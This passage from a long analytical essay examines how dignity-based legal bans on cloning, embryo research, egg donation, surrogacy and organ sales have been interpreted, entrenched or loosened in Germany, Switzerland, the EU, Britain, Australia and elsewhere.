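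The Act does not mention dignity, but in explaining the bill, the government defended the cloning ban by calling the deliberate assignment of a future person's genes a particularly blatant violation of human dignity. It defended section 5, which bans changes to inherited DNA, by arguing that nobody could develop the technique without experiments on people, and that the failures would be irreversible. The editing ban is therefore based on risk rather than dignity, though it carries the same maximum penalty as the cloning ban.

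The cloning ban may also have a gap like the one that embarrassed the British government in 2001. Section 8 defines an embryo as a fertilised egg capable of development, or a cell taken from an embryo that could itself develop into an individual, but cloning by nuclear transfer begins with an unfertilised egg. Lawyers who think the Act covers it point out that the definition says an embryo "shall already mean" a fertilised egg, which may leave room for other kinds of embryo. *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*, from DRZE, a national reference centre for bioethics, states that section 6 prohibits cloning by nuclear transfer. DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act bans therapeutic cloning at all. The Basic Law forbids judges to extend a criminal statute by analogy, so a defendant would have a serious argument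 that the ban does not cover nuclear transfer.

#### A date that moved

In 2000 the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle applied for public money to fund a project that needed imported embryonic stem cells. As *German Stem Cell Act* explains, his application started a national argument because scientists obtain such cells by destroying embryos, which the 1990 Act prohibited in Germany.

The first section of Germany's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) cites the state's duty to protect dignity and life and to guarantee the freedom of research. The Act bans the import and use of embryonic stem cells "as a matter of principle" but allows exceptions. The most important condition was that scientists could import only cells derived before 1 January 2002, so German demand could not cause anyone to destroy more embryos.

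Researchers soon complained that the older cells were contaminated with animal material and worse than newer ones. On 11 April 2008 the Bundestag moved the cutoff date to 1 May 2007, by 346 votes to 228. Supporters could say the principle was intact, since the new date was also in the past. Opponents replied that foreign laboratories would now expect another change and keep deriving cells with German customers in mind. By 2025 parliament had not moved the date again, which counts somewhat against that prediction. Still, an ordinary majority had changed what a dignity-based ban allowed in practice, without amending its first section.

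#### Embryo testing

In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, a doctor takes a few cells from an IVF embryo and tests them for a disease before deciding whether to transfer the embryo to the womb. Most German lawyers thought the 1990 Act forbade this. A Berlin doctor who had tested embryos for couples at risk of passing on serious disorders reported himself to the authorities, and in July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted him.

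Parliament then had to choose between a complete ban and limited permission. Opponents of limited permission argued that a doctor who creates several embryos to discard the defective ones is deciding which lives are worth living. Supporters answered that a woman could already have an abortion after a prenatal test had found the same disease, which they considered worse for her and for the foetus. In a free vote in July 2011, members chose limited permission by 326 to 260.

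The resulting section 3a makes testing a crime, with two exceptions. Doctors may test when the parents' genes make a serious hereditary disease highly likely, or to detect a defect that would probably cause a miscarriage or stillbirth. The woman must consent in writing after counselling, an ethics committee must approve, and the test must take place in a licensed centre. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court held that judges could fully review an ethics committee's refusal, and ruled for a couple at risk of having a child with a muscle-wasting disease.

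The 2011 law is hard to reconcile with the view that embryos have the full dignity of the airline passengers, since a couple's suffering could not then outweigh an embryo's dignity. The 260 members who opposed the law had enough votes to ask the Constitutional Court to review it, but did not. They may have feared a ruling that embryos outside the body had less protection than the 1990 Act gave them.

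#### The debate on egg donation

Section 1 of Germany's Embryo Protection Act forbids doctors to transfer one woman's egg to another, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. It exempts the donor and the recipient from punishment. *Reproductive Medicine in Transition*, from the Leopoldina, the country's national academy of sciences, explains that legislators wanted to protect children from "split motherhood", in which one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth. They allowed sperm donation, although it can also give a child two fathers.

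This is mainly a prediction about children's welfare, which research can test. The medical ethicist Claudia Wiesemann told Leopoldina that recent studies no longer support it. The academies recommended legalisation in 2019, and a government commission reached a similar view in 2024. Müller-Terpitz (2022) writes in *Fortpflanzungsmedizinrecht* that the medicine has advanced quickly while the law has not changed.

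The health minister, Nina Warken of the Christian Democrats, now wants the Bundestag to decide in a vote of conscience. Her plan would let women give away eggs left over from their own fertility treatment, so nobody would undergo an extraction just to donate. The coalition agreement does not promise such a change, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Health Minister Warken Pushes to Legalise Egg Donation*. Wiesemann thinks the plan would help few couples, because leftover eggs usually come from women who are infertile or no longer young.

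The remaining objections are mostly about donors. In its lobbying register entry *Beibehaltung des Verbots von Eizellspende* (2024), the women's rights group Terre des Femmes calls for keeping the ban on egg donation. The association of women lawyers, Deutscher Juristinnenbund, wants to abolish it. Its *Legalisierung der Eizellabgabe* (2024) argues that the interests at stake do not justify a criminal penalty. Either outcome is possible without amending the Basic Law.

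An ordinary majority could also tighten the statutes. The 1990 Act punishes only the doctor. In November 2026 the far-right AfD introduced a bill to punish people who hire a surrogate in Germany or abroad, as the Bundestag's *Leihmutterschaft* (2026) reports.

### Bans written into the Swiss constitution

Swiss voters added limits on reproductive medicine to their constitution in May 1992, and the new constitution they approved in April 1999 added an explicit ban on cloning. Article 119 now requires the federal government to protect human dignity, privacy and the family when it regulates reproductive medicine. It also bans all forms of cloning, changes to the genes of reproductive cells and embryos, embryo donation, all forms of surrogacy, and trade in human reproductive material. Legalising surrogacy would therefore require a national vote, with a majority of both voters and the country's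 26 cantons in favour.

A detailed rule leaves less room for interpretation than a general principle, but it is more likely to become inconvenient. Article 119 used to allow clinics to develop only as many embryos as they could implant immediately, which in practice meant three at most. That made embryo testing nearly useless. If each embryo has an even chance of inheriting a parent's genetic disorder, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three are affected, before allowing for embryos that fail to grow.

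The Swiss parliament asked the government to permit embryo testing in 2005, but this required a constitutional amendment and a new statute. On 14 June 2015, about 62 percent of voters and a majority of cantons approved the amendment, which let clinics develop as many embryos as the treatment requires. The statute then legalised the tests and set the limit at twelve embryos. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote on it, but lost in June 2016 by a similar margin. The statute took effect in September 2017, twelve years after parliament's request, whereas Germany had changed its law little more than a year after the Berlin doctor's acquittal.

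Putting these rules in the constitution therefore slowed change in Switzerland but did not prevent it, and it meant that any change had to be decided openly, by a public vote. Voters changed the rule on how many embryos a clinic may develop and kept the bans on cloning and surrogacy.

Egg donation is simpler, because only Switzerland's Reproductive Medicine Act forbids it. Both chambers of parliament voted in 2022 for a motion to legalise it for married couples. In January 2025 the government said it would include unmarried couples and prepare a draft by the end of 2026. DocCheck's *Eizellspende Deutschland eiert rum* describes Switzerland as preparing for a popular vote, but a statutory change goes to a vote only if opponents gather enough signatures.

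Sienkiewicz (2023), in *Die Eizellenspende legalisieren?*, an article published by the Swiss bishops' bioethics commission, objects that the argument for egg donation would also support surrogacy. If the state must not discriminate between couples who need sperm and couples who need eggs, it is hard to see how it could refuse surrogacy to two men who want a child. The logic may be right, but entrenching one ban in the constitution can make it safer to relax another, because legislators who legalize egg donation could not then allow surrogacy without a constitutional vote.

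The Swiss constitution does not define cloning, but the *Reproductive Medicine Act*, as published by Omnilex, defines it as "the artificial production of genetically identical organisms". Parliament could narrow that definition by an ordinary majority. Article 190 of the constitution requires courts to apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution, so no judge could strike the new definition down, though citizens could still demand a vote on it. It is therefore largely up to Swiss voters to enforce the limits of an entrenched rule, a job the Constitutional Court does in Germany.

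### The EU Charter

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens with an article on dignity modelled on the German one. In medicine and biology, Article 3, on the integrity of the person, requires informed consent and bans eugenic practices that aim to select people, making the human body a source of financial gain, and human reproductive cloning. The Charter became binding in December 2009. It has the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties, so its text is very hard to change.

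The ban on reproductive cloning in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds very few of the people who might clone someone. Under Article 51, the Charter applies to the EU's own institutions, and to member states only when they are implementing EU law. The EU has no general law on fertility treatment. If a private clinic cloned a child in a member state that had no ban of its own, the Charter would not make that a crime, but it would stop the EU from funding the clinic or passing a law that allowed its work. According to the Charter's official explanations, Article 3 neither authorises nor prohibits research cloning.

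Under a 2004 directive on human tissue, governments must try to ensure that donation is voluntary and unpaid, but they may compensate donors for expenses and inconvenience. *Doctors call for the modernization of the German Embryo Protection Act (ESchG)* (Bals-Pratsch and duBois, 2022) overstates the Charter's reach in stating that the Charter and the directive ban commercial egg donation in every member state. In Spain, according to DocCheck, a donor receives 800 to 1,000 euros per cycle, and most of the donors interviewed at a clinic in Valencia said they needed the money.

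### The Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, went further than the EU by adopting a binding treaty that requires states to change their own laws. The treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, opened for signature at Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. It prohibits creating embryos for research, and any intervention that aims to alter the genes of a person's descendants. A protocol of January 1998 bans any attempt "to create a human being genetically identical to another human being ...". The protocol defines "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes, which avoids the argument about mitochondrial DNA that the French ban allows.

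The protocol came into force in March 2001 and remains the only binding international treaty against human cloning. States may define "human being" for themselves, so the Netherlands could declare on signing that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born. Under that definition, the protocol does not prohibit research cloning.

States can also stay out of the convention. About thirty have ratified it, and a state must join it before it can join the protocol. Germany never signed, largely because critics there thought the treaty allowed too much, including some research on people who cannot consent. Britain and Belgium stayed out because they wanted to keep creating embryos for research. Germany and Britain both punish reproductive cloning under their own laws, so their objections were to other rules in the convention.

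Enforcement is weak as well. Individuals cannot bring a case under the convention. The European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on the convention's meaning, but in 2021 it rejected the first request, about psychiatric treatment, as outside its powers. Ratification mainly gives a government a reason to pass a law and makes repealing that law more embarrassing, since the government would have to leave the treaty first.

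### Two patent cases

The EU does have detailed law on patents. A 1998 directive on biotechnological inventions bars patents on processes for cloning human beings and on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". The directive does not define an embryo, so the EU's highest court had to.

Brüstle, whose grant application had led to the Stem Cell Act, held a German patent on nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would help to treat Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011) the European Court of Justice reasoned that legislators had intended the directive to exclude any patent that could affect respect for human dignity, so "embryo" needed a wide meaning. The judges included every fertilised human egg and every egg containing a transplanted nucleus. They also included unfertilised eggs stimulated to divide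 (parthenogenesis), because they understood that such eggs could begin to develop into a human being. An invention that required destroying an embryo was unpatentable, even if the patent application did not mention embryos.

Three years later, the European judges narrowed the last part of that definition. The Californian company International Stem Cell Corporation had applied for British patents on methods that used stimulated human eggs. Scientists agreed that such an egg divides for a few days and then stops, because normal development needs some genes that are active only when they come from a father. The High Court in London asked the European judges whether they had meant to include something that could never become a person. In *International Stem Cell Corporation* (2014), they answered that such an egg is not an embryo if, according to current scientific knowledge, it does not in itself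 have the inherent capacity to develop into a human being. They left it to national courts to decide whether an egg has that capacity.

In the second ruling, the judges narrowed the first by correcting a fact about biology, which made a class of inventions patentable. They did not question the principle of dignity, and the directive's wording stayed the same. If a later discovery showed that a stimulated human egg could develop unaided, such eggs would fall within the exclusion again.

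The first ruling also had smaller practical effects than its language suggests. The directive limits patents, so scientists could still do the research wherever national law allowed it. In 2012 the German Federal Court of Justice upheld a reduced version of Brüstle's patent, covering cells obtained without destroying embryos.

### Slovakia's amendment

On 26 September 2025 the Slovak parliament amended the constitution with exactly the 90 votes required, some of them from opposition Christian Democrats. Among other things, the amendment bans surrogacy agreements, recognises only two sexes and asserts Slovakia's authority over EU law on cultural and ethical questions that concern national identity.

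Slovak family law already treated the woman who gives birth as the mother and made any agreement to the contrary void, so the amendment changed little for anyone who might have hired a surrogate in Slovakia. It will mainly constrain future governments, which would need three-fifths of parliament to legalise surrogacy. Prime Minister Robert Fico defended the package chiefly as a way to protect tradition and national identity, so the surrogacy ban is a doubtful example of a dignity-based ban.

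The ban is also weakly entrenched, because another coalition with 90 votes could remove it as quickly as this one added it. Slovakia does not require a referendum to amend its constitution, and parliament has amended it more than twenty times since 1992.

### Who decides what dignity covers

Nobody can amend the German principle, so people who disagree about it argue over what it means. Thorsten Frei, then a leading Christian Democrat in the Bundestag, said in an interview that an embryo has human dignity (Cvrlje 2024, *Embryo kommt Menschenwürde zu*). According to Rheinisches Ärzteblatt (2024), the government commission that reported the same year gave a foetus's right to life less weight at eight weeks than at 22 weeks. One of its members, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, argued that there were good reasons to think the guarantee of dignity applied only from birth.

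The statutes of 2008 and 2011 are easy to defend if embryos have only a right to life, which parliament may limit, but both are open to challenge if embryos also have dignity in the sense of the aviation judgment.

In 2025 the Social Democrats nominated Brosius-Gersdorf to the Constitutional Court, whose judges need a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag. Christian Democrats withdrew their support hours before the vote in July. They cited a disputed accusation of plagiarism, but many had objected to her views on abortion and dignity. She gave up the candidacy in August. Without any change to Article 1, a court that shared her view could let parliament license embryo research, and a court that shared Frei's could strike down the exceptions for embryo testing.

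## How limits on embryo research were loosened

The German and Swiss parliaments relaxed their rules on embryos under constitutions that protect dignity. Britain and Australia have no such constitutional protection, so an ordinary parliamentary majority could change the law at any time. Both countries have loosened their limits on embryo research more than once and have kept their bans on reproductive cloning.

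### What counts as erosion

Erosion loosens a ban but keeps its principle in law, so outright repeal does not count. Legislators can write an exception for certain people or purposes, or amend the rule, for instance by changing the number of days it allows. A court or a minister can also redefine a word in the rule, as the European Court of Justice did in 2014 when it decided that some eggs stimulated to divide were not embryos.

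Sometimes scientists invent a technique that a ban's wording does not cover. The ban still forbids the same things, so strictly speaking it has not eroded, but people can now do something very similar to what it forbids. Legislators who know about this gap and leave it open have accepted that.

British law on embryo research does not appeal to dignity by name. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, refers instead to the embryo's "special status", which it bases on the embryo's potential. The limits still resemble a dignity-based ban in that no safety trial could show that a time limit was unnecessary, because growing an embryo in a dish for three weeks injures no patient.

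### The fourteen-day rule

The best-known limit bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. An ethics board advising the US health department proposed it in 1979, a year after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that keeping embryos alive was still difficult then, and that fourteen days seemed more than enough. According to the Baker Institute (2022), the United States never made the limit law, though scientists there use it as a guide.

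The British government appointed its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes a public debate between people who opposed all embryo research and people who would let scientists continue for as long as was technically possible. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed any research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. In 1984 the majority recommended legalising research, under licence, on embryos up to fourteen days old.

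Their biological reason was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears on about the fifteenth day and marks where the body's main axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so one could argue that no particular individual exists yet. *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, published by the British fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, objects that this is an odd basis for the rule, because no individual could ever develop from an embryo used in research. It adds that many people mistake the streak for the start of the nervous system, which comes later.

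Warnock also chose a number of days for the practical reason that a stage of development is open to argument. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". Inspectors could check a laboratory's records against the calendar.

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research completely, but its opponents blocked it by using up the time available. In April 1990 members voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made the fourteen-day limit law. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, explains that nobody may grow an embryo after the primitive streak appears or for more than fourteen days after the process of creating it began. Breaking the rule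 carries up to ten years in prison.

#### A limit nobody could reach

For its first 26 years in British law, the 14-day limit prevented no research that scientists were able to do. Until 2016, as Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, no one knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. The Act did restrain scientists in another way, by requiring a licence for any work on embryos. The time limit might have discouraged laboratories from trying to grow embryos for longer, though the teams that eventually succeeded did so while it was in force.

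In 2016 a British team and an American team reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* records that both ended their experiments by day 14. Continuing would have been a crime for the British scientists. No federal law stopped the Americans, so their decision is better evidence that the 14-day rule had moral or professional force, though they would also have risked losing funding and being unable to publish.

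Since then the limit has restrained researchers. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics states in a briefing on reform of the Act that scientists now destroy embryos at fourteen days because of the law, not because the embryos would die anyway. Chinese teams have grown monkey embryos for more than twenty days, which suggests that human embryos could also survive past fourteen days. Sarah Norcross, the director of PET, has argued that the limit also puts researchers off projects that come close to it.

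#### From 14 days to 30

At first the new methods changed little. The Nuffield Council held a workshop after the 2016 papers, and its former chair thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case before considering a change, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, was the first to loosen the fourteen-day limit. Its 2016 guidelines listed growing embryos past fourteen days as a prohibited activity. In May 2021 it took the practice off that list without setting a new limit. It asked national academies and regulators to consult the public, and suggested that where the public and the law allowed longer experiments, specialist committees could judge each proposal. Guidelines cannot override a statute, so British scientists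 still had to stop at fourteen days.

The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended 28 days, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes. Britain's regulator recommended the same limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would let scientists study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes, and how organs begin to form. Anyone who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific time limit for the project, and the regulator would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

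None of this has changed British law. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the government said it had no time for legislation on the 1990 Act in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

To extend the limit, Parliament would also have to drop the Act's ban on growing an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared. The Warnock committee used this biological marker to defend the limit, so legislators would need a different reason for stopping at day 30. By then the streak has disappeared and a simple heart is beating, although the embryo has no brain capable of feeling anything.

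The timing of these proposals has made some people doubt that the rule was ever a moral one. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at Oslo, observes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that scientists began asking for an extension when it became feasible to keep embryos alive past fourteen days. She suggests that the rule may have been only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She adds that the scientists who promise benefits also have the most to gain.

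A more charitable explanation of the timing is that until 2016 nobody could say what researchers might learn from an embryo's third week, so nobody had a reason to reopen the question. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the decades before 2016 are very weak evidence of how strong the rule was. The ten years since are better evidence, and the law has held through them.

### Mitochondrial donation

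Britain's 2008 rule let doctors place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, but ministers could make an exception for mitochondrial disease, which affects about one baby in 5,000 and can damage the brain, heart, muscles or eyes. Children inherit their mitochondria from their mothers. A woman with a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondrial DNA may be able to have IVF embryos tested and choose one with few faulty copies, but testing cannot help if nearly all her copies are faulty.

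For such women, a team in Newcastle offers pronuclear transfer. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, describe the procedure:

1. The team fertilises eggs from the patient and from a healthy donor, usually with sperm from the patient's partner.
2. Eight to thirteen hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, one holding the genes from the egg and the other the genes from the sperm. An embryologist removes both pronuclei from the donor's egg.
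3. The embryologist transfers the two pronuclei from the patient's egg into the donor's emptied egg, along with as little of the surrounding material as possible.
4. The reconstructed embryo grows for five or six days before a doctor places it in the patient's womb or freezes it for later.

The child inherits nuclear genes from both parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. The technique resembles the one that produced Dolly the sheep, but the nuclear genes come from a newly fertilised egg, so the child is not a copy of anyone. A related method, maternal spindle transfer, moves the mother's nuclear genes before fertilisation. This avoids using up one fertilised egg to save another, which matters to people who object to destroying embryos.

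#### The vote and the germ line

The Commons approved regulations to allow both methods on 3 February 2015, by 382 votes to 128. The Lords agreed three weeks later by 280 to 48.

Opponents argued that Parliament was crossing a line that almost every country had drawn, because a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. The government accepted that the change was heritable but denied that it was genetic modification, which its working definition limited to changes to nuclear DNA. Robert Winston, an IVF pioneer who was not against the technique, replied that it obviously was genetic modification.

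Winston was right about the ordinary meaning of the words. The government had made an exception and redefined genetic modification, so ministers could permit a heritable change while still saying that they opposed genetically modifying people. But the objection that nobody may design another person is much weaker here than it is against cloning. Mitochondria carry 37 genes, compared with roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, as *Leber hereditary optic neuropathy* notes, and parents who use a donor's mitochondria are not choosing a child's looks or abilities.

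Some American advisers suggested using only male embryos at first, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* warns that this could be the wrong precaution, because a mismatch between mitochondrial and nuclear genes may harm males more than females.

#### Eight children

In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight children, four girls and four boys, and that another woman was pregnant. These eight women were among 22 patients whose eggs the team had injected with sperm. Three of the 22 had no fertilised eggs that the team could use.

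*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight babies were healthy at birth. Five had no medical problems afterwards. One had a urinary infection, and another had brief muscle jerks, a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment after three months. The third had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. That child's mother had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy. All the children were developing normally. The doctors could not tell whether the procedure had contributed to any of the illnesses, because IVF and the mothers' own conditions also carry risks.

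A little of the mother's mitochondrial DNA is always transferred with the pronuclei. Standard tests found none of the faulty type in the blood of five newborns, and levels of 5, 12 and 16 percent in the other three. These levels are well below what usually causes disease, but they could differ in other tissues or rise with age. In about a fifth of stem cell lines made from such embryos, the mother's type eventually took over. Hyslop and colleagues therefore describe the treatment as a way to reduce risk, and doctors will have to follow the children for years.

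Parliament's exception has stayed narrow. The regulator has to approve each patient, and by the time of the 2025 reports it had approved 32 and rejected none. The check may be a formality, or the Newcastle doctors may apply only for women who clearly qualify. They had assessed 163 women and offered embryo testing to those it could help.

Australia passed a similar law in 2022, known as Maeve's Law after a girl with mitochondrial disease. It is more cautious than the British law, beginning with research, training and a clinical trial, and doctors cannot offer the procedure routinely until the government makes further regulations. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, a 2026 review, lists Britain and Australia as the only countries that regulate pronuclear transfer by law. In the United States, the spending rule on edited embryos blocks it. In 2016 a New York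 doctor announced that he had used spindle transfer for a couple in Mexico, where no specific law prohibited it.

### Australia's reversal on research cloning

Australia had already loosened a much broader ban. In 2002 its parliament unanimously passed the Prohibition of Human Cloning Act, which made it a crime to create a cloned embryo for any purpose. The Act also required an independent review within three years.

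The reviewers, led by the retired judge John Lockhart, recommended in December 2005 that scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research under licence. The government was reluctant, so Senator Kay Patterson, who had been health minister when the 2002 ban passed, introduced her own bill. Members voted according to conscience, and the bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 32 in November 2006 and the House of Representatives by 82 to 62 the following month.

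Parliament renamed the statute the Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act. Scientists could now clone embryos under licence, but could not grow them for more than fourteen days, and placing one in a womb remained a serious crime. Parliament kept its ban on creating embryos from eggs and sperm for research, perhaps because legislators thought these embryos had a better claim to become children than cloned ones.

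Supporters defended research cloning mainly as a way to develop cures, hoping to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject. Within a year of the vote, scientists in Japan and the United States had turned human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Research cloning lost much of its appeal, and Australian laboratories made little use of the new licences. Opponents could fairly say that parliament had given up a principle for benefits that mostly came from a different method.

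The review clause probably mattered as much as the promised cures. It kept the question open by guaranteeing supporters of research cloning a hearing on a fixed date, before reviewers whose job was to ask whether the law still made sense.

### Embryo models

Since about 2021 scientists have been able to grow human stem cells into clusters that organise themselves much as an early embryo does. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled an embryo at about fourteen days, without using sperm, an egg or a womb. Scientists hope to use such models to learn why pregnancies fail and which medicines harm a developing embryo. They can also make the models in large numbers, whereas patients donate few real embryos.

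Most laws on embryos date from a time when every embryo began as an egg. Britain's Act applies to a "live human embryo" without fully defining one, and the Nuffield Council's briefing places embryo models outside the existing rules. If that is right, the fourteen-day limit does not apply to embryo models. McKay (2026) reports in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no American law settles when a model becomes an embryo.

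A broad definition can cause the opposite problem. Australian law counts as an embryo anything with a human genome that has begun organised development and could reach the primitive streak stage, however it was made. Australia's regulator decided that certain embryo models met this definition, so scientists needed a licence to make them and had to follow the limits for embryos. The Nuffield Council says this interpretation has effectively halted research on these models in Australia, and it opposes regulating models as embryos in Britain.

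Long before these models existed, a Commons committee warned that any definition based on how an embryo was made, or on what it could become, would either end up in court or fail to keep up with technology (conclusions reprinted in Times Higher Education, 2005). The committee advised Parliament to specify which embryos doctors could place in a womb. Parliament did so in 2008, but the rule only forbids transferring the wrong kind of embryo. If a model is not an embryo, a defendant could argue that the ban does not apply.

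For now, scientists rely mainly on guidance, including a voluntary British code published in 2024. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines to require a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight for every experiment with a three-dimensional embryo model. The guidelines also prohibit placing a model in a human or animal womb, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive as a baby. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to add the ban on transfer to the Act and to state that models and embryos are legally distinct.

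Nobody has shown that a human embryo model could develop into a baby, and the present ones probably could not. If scientists improve them enough, it will be hard to explain why the law protects an embryo made from an egg but not one made from skin cells that can develop in the same way. The Warnock committee did not have to choose between origin and potential as the basis for protection, because in 1984 only embryos made from eggs could develop into babies.

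### Slippery slope or open compromise

Campaigners against embryo research see a pattern in these changes. Right To Life UK's *HFEA propose removal of 14-day limit for experimenting on human embryos* compares the proposed extension with the 2008 Act, which allowed scientists to create human-animal hybrid embryos and parents to have "saviour siblings", children whose tissue matches that of a sick brother or sister. The 2001 regulations, which extended research from fertility to serious disease, and the 2015 vote on mitochondria also gave scientists or patients more freedom, as almost every major change has.

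A slippery-slope argument holds only if taking one step makes the next harder to refuse, either because the same reasoning covers both or because the first step leads some people to want the second. A series of steps in one direction is not enough to establish this.

Most defenders of the British system hold a gradualist view, on which an embryo's moral status grows as it develops. A House of Commons committee endorsed this view in 2005 as the most ethically sound and pragmatic. But if status grows gradually, an embryo's status on day fifteen cannot differ much from its status on day fourteen, and the same argument applies to each later day. The gradualist's best reply is that the law needs a line somewhere and that the public should choose it. This reply justifies having a limit but doesn't explain why any particular limit should last.

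There is also evidence that each step creates support for the next. Britain now has a regulator, research teams and patients' groups with an interest in embryo research, and several of them have asked for the 14-day limit to be extended. BBC Science Focus reports in *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* that members of the public largely backed longer research but worried it might lead to genetically altered humans.

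However, the stricter bans have survived, although a slippery slope should have removed them by now. Thirty-six years after Parliament legalised embryo research, it is still a crime in Britain to place a cloned embryo, or one with edited nuclear DNA, in a woman. Parliament also tightened the law in 2008, when it banned choosing a child's sex for social reasons. The main relaxations followed public debate and recorded votes, so they look more like open revisions of a compromise than an uncontrolled slide.

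The first weakness of this defence is that people disagree about what the core prohibition was. For someone who believes that an embryo has the same dignity as a child, it was the principle that nobody may destroy embryos for research, which Britain abandoned in 1990. In Australia, the core prohibition covered all human cloning until parliament voted to narrow it.

The other weakness is that hardly anyone has lobbied against the bans that survived. Legislators relaxed limits under pressure for mitochondrial disease, which had identifiable patients, and for stem cell research, which scientists promised would lead to cures. Reproductive cloning has had no comparable lobby.

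Greely proposes a new limit that would let scientists study embryos for the first four or five weeks, because tissue from miscarriages and abortions is very hard to obtain for that period and easier to obtain afterwards. Once scientists had this other source, they would have less reason to ask for more time, so the limit might well last. The fourteen-day rule went unchallenged until 2016 for much the same reason.

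## Organ sale bans and the black market

Bans on selling organs show what happens to a dignity-based ban when people badly want what it forbids. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a person, but many thousands of people need a kidney, and some are willing to buy one.

About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. Surgeons in the United States transplanted nearly 28,000 in 2024, about 6,400 of them from living donors. Roughly 9,000 people on the waiting list die or become too ill for a transplant each year. Dialysis keeps patients alive while they wait by using a machine to filter their blood, but it is expensive, and most would live longer with a transplant. Kidney failure costs American taxpayers $52 billion a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026). Worldwide, surgeons transplant about 110,000 kidneys a year,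 and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that transplants of all organs meet no more than a tenth of the need.

### Gifts and sales

Most healthy people can live well with one kidney, and governments praise those who donate the other. A paid donor has the same operation and faces the same surgical risk, so the objection to selling must be about the money.

Many opponents of organ sales say that the body is not merchandise. Kant objected to selling a tooth on similar grounds, and the EU Charter's rule against profit from the body expresses the same idea. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) recounts that Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but told transplant surgeons that trading in organs treats the body as an object and so violates human dignity. This objection would apply even if every seller were well paid and stayed healthy.

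Opponents also argue that payment exploits the poor, since rich people don't sell their kidneys. This objection depends more on circumstances than the dignity objection does. A government could act as the only buyer, set a high price, pay for sellers' lifelong medical care, and then check whether they came to regret selling.

Economists often reply that poor people already take dangerous jobs for money, and nobody thinks this diminishes their humanity. A defender of the ban can answer that a miner sells his work, not a part of himself. Religious authorities disagree too. Roth cites Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, who held that someone who sells a kidney to save a life does a good deed, even if he would not have given it for free. But he thought the community should examine its conscience for letting anyone become so desperate.

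### The law

In 1983 a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, proposed to buy kidneys from poor people, including foreigners, and sell them to American patients. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which makes it a crime to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration". The United States Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) sets the maximum penalty at five years in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both. Donors may still recover their travel costs and lost wages.

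Congress had mixed reasons for banning organ sales. A Senate committee wrote that body parts should not be viewed as commodities. Representative Henry Waxman said that they "should not be treated like fenders in an auto junkyard", but also predicted that voluntary donation would collapse and that patients would face greater health risks. The objection to treating body parts as commodities does not depend on those predictions, so the American ban counts as dignity-based on a fairly broad reading, even though the Act does not mention dignity.

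India was a centre of the organ trade when it passed its Transplantation of Human Organs Act in 1994. The Act bans commercial dealing and allows living people to donate to close relatives. Anyone else may donate out of "affection or attachment" if an official committee approves. Brokers have exploited this exception by coaching sellers to pose as friends of the family.

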